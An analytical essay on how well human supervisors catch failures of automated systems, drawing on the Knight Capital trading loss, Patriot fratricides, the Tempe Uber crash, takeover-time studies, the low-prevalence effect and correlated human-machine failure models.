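When a system needs approval before it acts, the person doesn't have to react faster than the system to stop a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Scharre describes how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. Waiting for approval slows a system down, though, and it only helps if the person actually judges each case. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person who merely approves a computer's decisions gives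 an automated process "a veneer of human oversight".

A supervisor watches a system that keeps operating, so they must notice a failure and intervene before it causes harm. A system that requests help can give a person more time to respond, for instance if the request comes while a car is still stopped at the kerb. But this doesn't help with mistakes the system makes with high confidence, because it never reports them.

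An emergency stop requires fewer steps in the chain than other interventions. Someone who sees a warehouse robot crushing shelves can press the stop button without knowing which part has failed or how to repair it. In the supervisor example, removing the steps of understanding and choosing would raise the probability of catching the failure from 0.62 to 0.72. This advantage disappears when stopping is itself dangerous.

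Withdrawing a fleet after an accident cannot help the first victims, but it can protect everyone who would have encountered other copies of the same system. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which mostly detects and remedies failures afterwards. Withdrawal is both, since it responds to one accident and prevents the next. Manheim and Homewood also point out that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. An operator who learns of a dangerous fault therefore needs a working way to take the vehicles off the road the same day.

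The difference between making harm rarer and making it smaller matters most in the tail. The rare-disaster system from earlier has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. A supervisor with a catch probability of 0.62 reduces that chance to about 1 in 2,600 and the expected toll from 1 death a year to 0.38, but a disaster that does happen still kills 1,000 people. An emergency stop that always limits the disaster to 100 deaths leaves its chance at 1 in 1,000 but reduces the expected toll to 0.1 deaths a year. The supervisor lowers the whole exceedance curve, while the stop cuts it off above 100 deaths.

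No stop works every time. If this one fails in a tenth of disasters, the yearly chance that 1,000 people die is still 1 in 10,000.

### Splitting the expected loss into three factors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, include the size of the harm in the calculation. They write the expected loss per decision as

$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H].$$

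$P(F)$ is the probability that the system fails, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the level of automation is $A$, and $E[S \mid H]$ is the average severity of that harm. $A$ ranges from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah score a system on how much it decides alone, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures, and take the highest of the three scores as $A$.

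The middle factor is one minus the catch probability, so the product of the first two factors is the formula for the catastrophe rate. Srivastava and Sah also prove that the middle factor equals the probability that a wrong output takes effect, provided that every wrong output that takes effect causes harm. This result is useful because a company may see too few harmful events to measure the factor directly, but it can measure how quickly its staff detect and override wrong outputs. The condition is more realistic for payments sent to the wrong account than for driving, where a car that runs a red light usually hits nobody.

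In the main worked example, a lender uses AI to process 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures cause harm, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the expected loss is $225,000. All of these figures are assumptions, including the reviewers' success rate.

Srivastava and Sah conclude that companies with highly automated systems tend to spend too much on improving the model and too little on oversight, but this doesn't follow from their equation. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the expected loss. In the highly automated version of the loan example, reducing the failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 per application, while reducing the share of failures that get through by one point saves $15. The comparison is a little unfair, since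 one point of the failure rate is a third of all the failures, but it shows that the best investment depends on what each improvement costs. Srivastava and Sah leave collecting data on these costs to future work.

The decomposition assumes, among other things, that harm occurs only when the system fails. This excludes accidents caused by a person wrongly intervening while the system was working well.

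Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, but they doubt this because a company may test a highly automated system more or less carefully than a less automated one. Adding a supervisor can change how others behave. The UN disarmament institute UNIDIR notes in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that backups can encourage operators to take more risks. If a developer releases software earlier because a supervisor can catch its mistakes, and dangerous failures double as a result, the supervisor's 2.6-fold reduction shrinks to 1.3-fold.

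The assumption that matters most for catastrophes is that average severity is the same at every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah list whether this holds as an open question and note that an AI agent's failures may build up over many actions before anyone detects them. Where harm builds up, a person who steps in sooner changes severity, the third factor, much more than the second.

### Knight Capital

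On 1 August 2012, a software error lasting about 45 minutes cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, the old code kept sending orders without checking how many shares it had already traded, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

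Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up but could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The technology team searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In trying to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then started running the old code too.

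The staff had therefore completed the first step of the chain and were stuck on the second. They could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault, but Knight had no guidance on when to do so.

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If it had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. It probably built up less evenly, because the failed repair made matters worse partway through, so an early stop might have limited the loss even further.

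An automatic limit could have blocked the orders faster than any person. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. Together, these positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so a working limit would have taken effect within seconds.

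Srivastava and Sah use Knight Capital as their case study and imagine that it had a stop within five minutes and human approval of unusual orders. They assume that these controls together would have reduced the probability of harm after a failure to 0.15 while leaving the severity at $500 million, for an expected loss of about $74 million. Approval might have prevented the loss altogether. With a five-minute stop alone, Knight would almost certainly still have lost money, but much less. A large broker may survive a sure loss of about $50 million, but a 15% chance of losing $500 million could ruin it.

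Srivastava and Sah also use the case to work out how likely the failure was. They put the loss at $440 million and write

$$\$440\text{ million} \approx P(F) \times 0.9 \times \$500\text{ million},$$

which gives $P(F) \approx 0.98$. They conclude that Knight's process for installing software was almost certain to fail.

This inference fails because the paper's equation uses the loss from a single day on which the failure had already happened. The left-hand side should be the expected loss, averaged over all the occasions on which Knight installed software, including those when nothing went wrong. The loss on that day would have been just as large if such installations failed only once in 10,000 times, so we cannot infer the probability of failure from its size.

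On the right-hand side of the formula, Srivastava and Sah also use Knight's automation score, 0.9, in place of a probability, and their estimate of the maximum exposure, $500 million, in place of an average. With the SEC's figure of $460 million for the loss, the same calculation gives $P(F) = 1.02$, but a probability can't exceed 1.

To estimate $P(F)$, an analyst would need to know how many times Knight had installed software and how many of those installations had failed. One serious failure in 500 installations, for example, would suggest a rate of about 0.2%. The SEC's order mentions an earlier incident in October 2011, in which Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data, but it doesn't give the number of successful installations.

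### Limiting how often a weapon repeats an error

Scharre applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. He defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do before somebody corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how much time passes between the failure and the correction.

He compares weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person launches it at a particular radar. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and picks its own target. If both had a fault that made them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, a HARM would have little time and space to find a wrong target, and the operator could stop launching more after one mistake. A Harpy would be more likely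 to find one, and the operator might be unable to recall the others already in the air. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval to fire could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of ammunition.

An operator can keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe without being more accurate than the machine. The operator may well approve the first wrong strike, but can see the result and refuse the next one. If the operator has only a 50% chance of realising that something is wrong after each wrong strike, there will be two wrong strikes on average. Without an operator, ten faulty drones with four missiles each could make 40. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, which halts trading when prices fall too fast.

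Copies of the same weapon make the problem worse, because a software fault in one is probably present in all of them. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

Scharre's main evidence is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. First, the system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, and the operator accepted the classification. Nine days later, an operator responded to a false missile alarm by switching the system to "ready" while it was in automatic firing mode, and it fired immediately. The two shootdowns killed three people.

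People had control of the Patriot both times, so the case shows how little a person may do to prevent a first error. Scharre argues that the operators did prevent many more errors, because they regained control and halted the system after each incident. This is plausible, since a day after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery's radar, and Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But nobody knows how many aircraft a fully automatic Patriot would have shot down, so any estimate of the lives the operators saved is a guess.

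A person can limit repeated errors only if they learn of one before the next occurs. Scharre accepts that this is often impossible when many missiles or rockets arrive at once. He reports that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can switch them off. These weapons mostly protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where the operators can physically disable them. A remote supervisor depends on software and a radio link, and an enemy who breaks into the software could both make the weapon attack the wrong targets and lock the supervisor out.

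If a weapon loses its link to its operator, the outcome depends on what the designers chose. They can restrict the weapon to targets that a person has already approved, or let it continue alone. Scharre generally prefers to keep a person involved, but a commander may, for example, value radio silence and the surprise it makes possible more than the ability to shut a weapon down, according to UNIDIR. UNIDIR also doubts that a person is a dependable backup even when the link works, because operators often have a very incomplete picture of what a complex system is doing.

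Limiting repetition also does not help if the first error is itself the catastrophe. One mistaken strike during a crisis could start a war, and stopping a second strike might not end it. A person can reliably intervene before such an error only if the system needs their approval to act, and the Tornado's crew died after an operator had given that approval.

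## How reliably people intervene

The success rates in the examples so far were invented. Researchers have measured real ones, mostly in experiments where a car hands control back to its driver and in screening tasks, where people search images for rare targets such as tumours or weapons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, in which a person takes control when a system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person notices that the system is behaving wrongly. A driver who hears an alarm only has to take control, but if the car has not detected its own mistake, the driver must notice the error first.

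### Takeover times

Takeover time runs from the moment a car asks for help, or a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgency explains part of this range, with an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so a slow response in a calm situation doesn't mean that the same driver would be too late in an emergency.

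For safety, the slowest responses matter more than the average. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports a mean takeover time of 3.98 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.85, but the slowest driver took 16.3 seconds. If the times followed a normal distribution, a response that slow would occur less than once in 10 billion takeovers. The normal distribution used earlier for the example supervisor therefore underestimates how often slow responses occur. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that takeover times typically have this long tail of slow responses. They warn that a car that allows only the average time will not give slower drivers enough time to take over.

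Some cars give drivers far less than the average takeover time. In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before drifting out of their lane. Even the fastest group in the pooled experiments took longer than that on average.

Taking over also doesn't end the danger at once. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steered and controlled their own speed while the driver supervised. In 2,031 of the analysed takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off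 than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Any calculation that assumes full braking from the driver's first touch of the pedal is therefore optimistic.

The dataset contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't. Estimating the catch probability requires those cases too.

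### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make people worse at the work it leaves them. Designers automate the routine tasks and leave the person the hardest one, watching for the unexpected and dealing with it. But the routine tasks were also how the person practised. A driver whose car brakes for pedestrians, judges gaps and corrects skids practises these skills only when the car fails. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists Bainbridge's paper among the works showing that automation often erodes people's ability to catch what a machine misses.

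The loss of skill can be hard to see while the automation works. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a person and an automatic checker who look for the same error. The probability that they miss it is

$$m = \Phi\left(a - b\sqrt{I_0 + NK + G}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used earlier for lateness, $b$ is the size of the error, and $a$ depends on how many false alarms they may raise. The terms under the root measure the evidence available. $I_0$ is the baseline, $K$ is the person's skill, $N$ is the number of inspection steps, and $G$ is the checker's contribution.

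For example, suppose we allow false alarms in 5% of cases, so that $a = 1.645$, and let $b = 1$ and $I_0 = 1$. A practised person contributes $NK = 8$, and an unpractised person contributes 3. The checker contributes 16 when it works and 0 when it is down.

| | Checker working | Checker down |
|---|---|---|
| Practised person | misses 0.04% | misses 9% |
| Unpractised person | misses 0.2% | misses 36% |

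A manager would need thousands of errors to notice that the person had lost skill while the checker was working, but the same loss quadruples the number of missed errors when the checker stops. The model's inputs are invented, and it does not show how quickly people lose skill.

People can also miss failures because they have stopped looking. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises two long-standing findings. People detect a signal less often the rarer it is and the longer they have been watching for it, an effect called the vigilance decrement. They also check very reliable automation less as its failure rate drops, which researchers call automation complacency.

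Checking less can be a reasoned choice. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who often checked less because further checks seemed not worth the effort. One described examining a system's work at first, then deciding to leave it alone once it was doing well. However, a run of good results is weak evidence about rare failures.

Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visibly broken code, but when they missed silent defects, they were often highly confident. One of the 12 people interviewed said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article was a reminder to check its work more carefully. If visible failures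 are what prompt people to look closely, users of a better system are prompted less often.

### When failures become rarer

If supervisors catch a smaller share of failures as a system becomes more reliable, this can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a system has 100 dangerous failures a year and its supervisors catch 90% of them, so 10 end in catastrophe. Engineers then reduce the failures to 10 a year. If the supervisors still caught 90%, there would be one catastrophe a year. If they caught only half, there would be five, so a tenfold reduction in failures would only halve the number of catastrophes.

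In general, if failures become $k$ times rarer while the catch probability changes from $C_1$ to $C_2$, the number of catastrophes falls by a factor of

$$k \times \frac{1 - C_1}{1 - C_2}.$$

| Catch probability before | Catch probability after | Effect of making failures ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10-fold reduction |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.3-fold reduction |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2-fold reduction |
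| 0.9 | 0 | no change |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | no change |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 5-fold increase |

If engineers make failures ten times rarer, supervisors who had a catch probability of 0.9 cannot more than cancel that gain, even if they stop catching anything. If their catch probability was 0.99, a fall to 0.9 is enough to cancel the gain, because they then miss ten times as large a share of failures. Any further fall leaves more uncaught failures than before the improvement.

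The best evidence that people get worse in this way comes from screening tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. For every 1,000 images, that means 35 of 500 targets missed at 50% and 3 of 10 missed at 1%, so misses became only about 12 times rarer when targets became 50 times rarer.

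On this evidence, a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is a pessimistic assumption. It makes the share of missed failures grow fivefold when failures become ten times rarer, whereas in Wolfe's experiment the share of missed targets grew about fourfold when targets became 50 times rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, reports a similar increase across a wide range of tasks, with miss rates rising from 10% to 30–40% when targets were made rare.

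Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The hospital's experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists did when they later examined all 100 mammograms in one session, where cancer was common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these field figures also reflect how hard the targets are to see.

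Caruso and colleagues explain that rarity changes people's willingness to report a target much more than their ability to tell one from its surroundings. People demand more evidence before they say yes and, according to a leading theory, also stop searching sooner. Feedback seems to matter too. In an experiment on spotting road hazards, rarity made people miss more of them only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. A driver who supervises a reliable car gets something like this feedback all the time, because each uneventful mile confirms that they didn't need to step in.

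How far these results apply to supervising a machine is uncertain. A screener judges separate images, while a safety driver watches a continuous scene and may go thousands of miles between dangerous failures. The lowest rate in the meta-analysis was 1 target in 100 images. Research cited in the investigation of the crash described next did find an effect in the same direction for automation, with people detecting failures less well in systems that seldom fail. But the screening results can't show how much detection would drop for a particular vehicle.

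### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

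| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The car recognises that a collision is imminent but holds off braking |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
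| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Uber's car kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. If, after that second, hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

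The design therefore depended on the operator, and every step of her intervention failed. She did not notice the pedestrian because she was looking down. When she looked up, she had one second to understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. She began steering too late to make a difference. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

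The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It calculated that she could have stopped the car by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. This estimate seems cautious because it leaves about two seconds for braking, roughly the time the car needed to stop. At the measured braking force, the car needed only about 21 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour. It covered that distance in 1.1 seconds at that speed, so she would have had about 2.8 seconds to respond. In the pooled experiments, drivers whose job was to supervise took 2.14 seconds on average, so many attentive people would have stopped in time, but probably not all. An operator with a foot already over the brake, as Uber's training required, should have been faster than the drivers in those experiments, who started with their feet off the pedals.

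About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same drive, the car warned the operator that it was handing back control, and she took over after three seconds. If it had also warned her when it first detected the pedestrian, the same response time would have left her 2.6 seconds, enough to stop. But a car that sounded an alarm for every object it could not classify would give many false alarms, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

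The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That fits the circumstances, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But she had put the phone in place and it was already streaming when the drive began, so her attention did not fade over a long drive. A company can more easily detect an operator who deliberately watches television than one whose mind wanders.

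Uber could monitor its operators through cameras in its cars, and from April 2017 to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or noticed the operator's phone.

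### What improves intervention

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives a fairer estimate of each effect than comparing different experiments does.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Nothing held in the hands, compared with a handheld device | 1.33 seconds faster |
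| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request to take over, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A takeover the driver can anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |

The figures for alert type and for anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The gain from a second takeover suggests that drills help, but the experiments repeated the takeover in the same session or in a second session, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

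Responding one second faster helps most when time is short. The example supervisor, who needs 6 seconds on average and has exactly 6 available, acts in time in half of all cases. If practice cuts the average to 5 seconds, the share rises to 69%, and the catch probability rises from 0.38 to 0.53. With 10 seconds available, the same practice raises the catch probability by only about 0.01.

Warning drivers earlier also helps, although they use up some of the extra time. According to meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each additional second of warning lengthens takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, leaving a net gain of 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. In a study described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues found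 that very long warning times stop helping and can do harm, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

One promising way to help people catch rare failures is to insert test events, so that there is more to find. Airports already do this with a system that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays to 250 real ones, the students found more of the real Ts. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and the students spent about 8% longer on displays without a T.

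In further experiments, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how closely the test targets resemble the real ones. People searched harder for the features they had recently been finding. Inserted tests could therefore keep a safety driver alert to late braking or missed pedestrians, but they are unlikely to help much with a kind of failure nobody has thought to include.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what hospitals get by having two people read each image. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other failures. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked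 at made no difference, and recording them on video improved detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity.

Incentives can help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets made people faster and more accurate at finding rare ones, though rarity still affected their search more than reward did. Misleading feedback also works, but it may overcorrect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerating people's misses made them report cancer too readily. A safety driver who overreacted in the same way would brake for hazards that weren't there.

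After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It also brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. The NTSB welcomed the monitoring and the second operator but did not measure how much either raised the chance of catching a failure. The camera alert would have addressed the operator's behaviour directly, since she looked away for at least three seconds seven times in the three minutes before the crash. The four-hour limit would have made no difference, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The value of a second operator is harder to judge, because some experiments in which two people search for the same rare target have found an improvement and others have found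 none.

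## Why people and machines fail in the same situations

If two safety drivers each miss 10% of hazards, the share that both miss is more than 1%, because both are more likely to miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road than one on a sunny crossing. The share would be 1% (10% of 10%) only if one driver's misses were unrelated to the other's. The same can happen with a driver and a machine. Engineers call this dependence, the tendency of two protections to fail in the same situations.

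### Why one failure makes another more likely

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system that works if either of its two pumps starts. Suppose each pump fails to start in 1 of 10 emergencies. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail in 1 of 100. But the first pump's failure is some evidence that conditions are harsh, which makes the second more likely to fail too. In the worst case, a tenth of emergencies stop every pump of this type and the rest stop none, so the second pump adds nothing. The true chance that both fail is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

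In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee worked out the same idea for software. Some makers of aircraft and railway systems have separate teams write two programs for the same job, hoping that the teams make different mistakes. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each situation $x$ has a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails in it. Two separately written programs fail independently in any one situation, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all situations gives

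$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \left(E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(X)),$$

where $E$ is the average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs, and $\text{Var}$ is the variance. The first term is what we get by multiplying the two failure probabilities. The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult, and otherwise it is positive. Multiplying is therefore too optimistic even if the two teams never exchange a word.

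Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program spends 99% of its time in a situation that every team handles correctly, and the rest in four situations where its chance of failing is between 0.1 and 0.7. One program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

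They also describe a well-known 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version. A second protection can be well worth having even when multiplication exaggerates its value. (The average hides a lot of variation, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.)

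### A supervisor and a machine

A person and a machine don't find the same situations equally hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to allow for such differences in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They were still writing about software, but the mathematics applies equally to a supervisor. Let $\theta_M(x)$ be the probability that the machine fails in situation $x$, and $\theta_H(x)$ the probability that the person would miss that failure. Then

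$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_M(X)] \, E[\theta_H(X)] + \text{Cov}(\theta_M(X), \theta_H(X)).$$

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for the person too, and negative if they tend to be easy for the person.

For example, suppose that 99% of the situations a driverless car meets are easy and 1% are hard, such as heavy rain at night.

| | Easy situations (99%) | Hard situations (1%) | Average over all situations |
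|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fails | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00011 |
| Person misses the failure | 5% | 60% | 5.55% |
| Both | 0.0000005 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

In a million situations, the machine fails 110 times, and 100 of those failures occur in hard situations, where the person misses 60 of them. About 60 failures therefore end in an accident, so the person reduces accidents only 1.8-fold. If the person missed failures at their average rate of 5.55%, about 6 would end in an accident, an 18-fold reduction. In the formula, the product of the averages accounts for 6 of the accidents and the covariance for the other 54.

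The error comes from averaging the person's performance over all situations instead of only those where the machine fails. A company could easily make this error by testing its supervisors with simulated failures at random moments, because 99% of the tests would fall in easy situations. Its supervisors would catch 94% of the simulated failures but only 45% of the real ones.

It could also spend its training budget on the wrong situations. If supervisors stopped missing anything in easy situations, the true reduction would barely change, from 1.82-fold to 1.83-fold, even though the reduction estimated by the independence calculation would rise from 18-fold to 167-fold. Halving their misses in hard situations would double the true reduction to 3.6-fold, but the estimate would rise only to 19-fold.

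Dependence can also worsen as the machine improves. Suppose an earlier version of the car failed in 1 of every 1,000 easy situations. It would have failed 1,090 times per million situations, mostly in easy ones, and the supervisor would have caught 90% of the failures, leaving about 110 accidents. Engineers then fix 99% of the failures in easy situations, which gives the car in the table. Failures are now ten times rarer, but accidents fall only from 110 to 60, because the supervisor now catches only 45% of failures despite being as skilled and attentive as before. If the supervisor also became less vigilant as failures became rarer, that share would fall further.

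Littlewood raises a similar possibility for hardware. Making each component more reliable might not reduce the shared failures, which would then make up a growing proportion of the total. He found little hard evidence either way. I expect the effect to be common in driving, since developers can most easily fix the failures that occur in ordinary traffic.

The covariance is hard to measure. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating how difficult a single situation is for software would take many separately written programs. Difficulty is easier to estimate for human supervisors, since a simulator can present the same failure to fifty drivers, but only in situations that somebody has thought to simulate. Human reliability methods often use preset levels of dependence instead.

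### Reading mammograms with a computer aid

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how people and machines fail together. A computer aid marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Unlike in a driverless car, the person makes the decision and the machine is there to catch lapses of attention.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, began with the covariance formula but found it too restrictive because it assumes that the reader and the aid fail independently on any given X-ray. A reader who sees the aid's marks may be influenced by them, so the second model gives the reader two miss rates for each kind of cancer, one for when the aid has marked the cancer and one for when it hasn't. The numbers are invented, though Strigini and colleagues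 consider their orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cancers (90%) | Difficult cancers (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a marked cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses an unmarked cancer | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses the cancer overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Readers miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the aid ten times less likely to fail on easy cancers would lower the miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers even when the aid doesn't mark them. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though only a tenth of cancers are difficult. With a perfect aid, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they also misjudge some cancers that the aid has marked.

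The "difficult" group might contain some cancers that both the reader and the aid usually find and others that both usually miss. Readers could then miss a much smaller share of marked cancers than of unmarked ones even if they ignored the marks, so a large gap between the two miss rates does not prove that the marks help.

To separate these explanations, researchers need readers who never see the aid's marks. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers the X-rays of 60 patients along with the aid's output. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the aid failed on 20 of those. Another 19 readers then examined the same X-rays without the aid. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled a patient with cancer.

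| What the aid did | Readers without the aid | Readers with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only the wrong places (11 cases) | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 46% | 21% |
| All 30 cancers | 68% | 52% |

The readers without the aid found 90% of the cancers it had marked but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. They never saw its marks, so the difference arose because the same cancers were hard for both the readers and the aid. The readers with the aid found even fewer of the unmarked cancers, which suggests that the absence of marks misled them. They may have searched less carefully, or dismissed something suspicious because the aid had not marked it.

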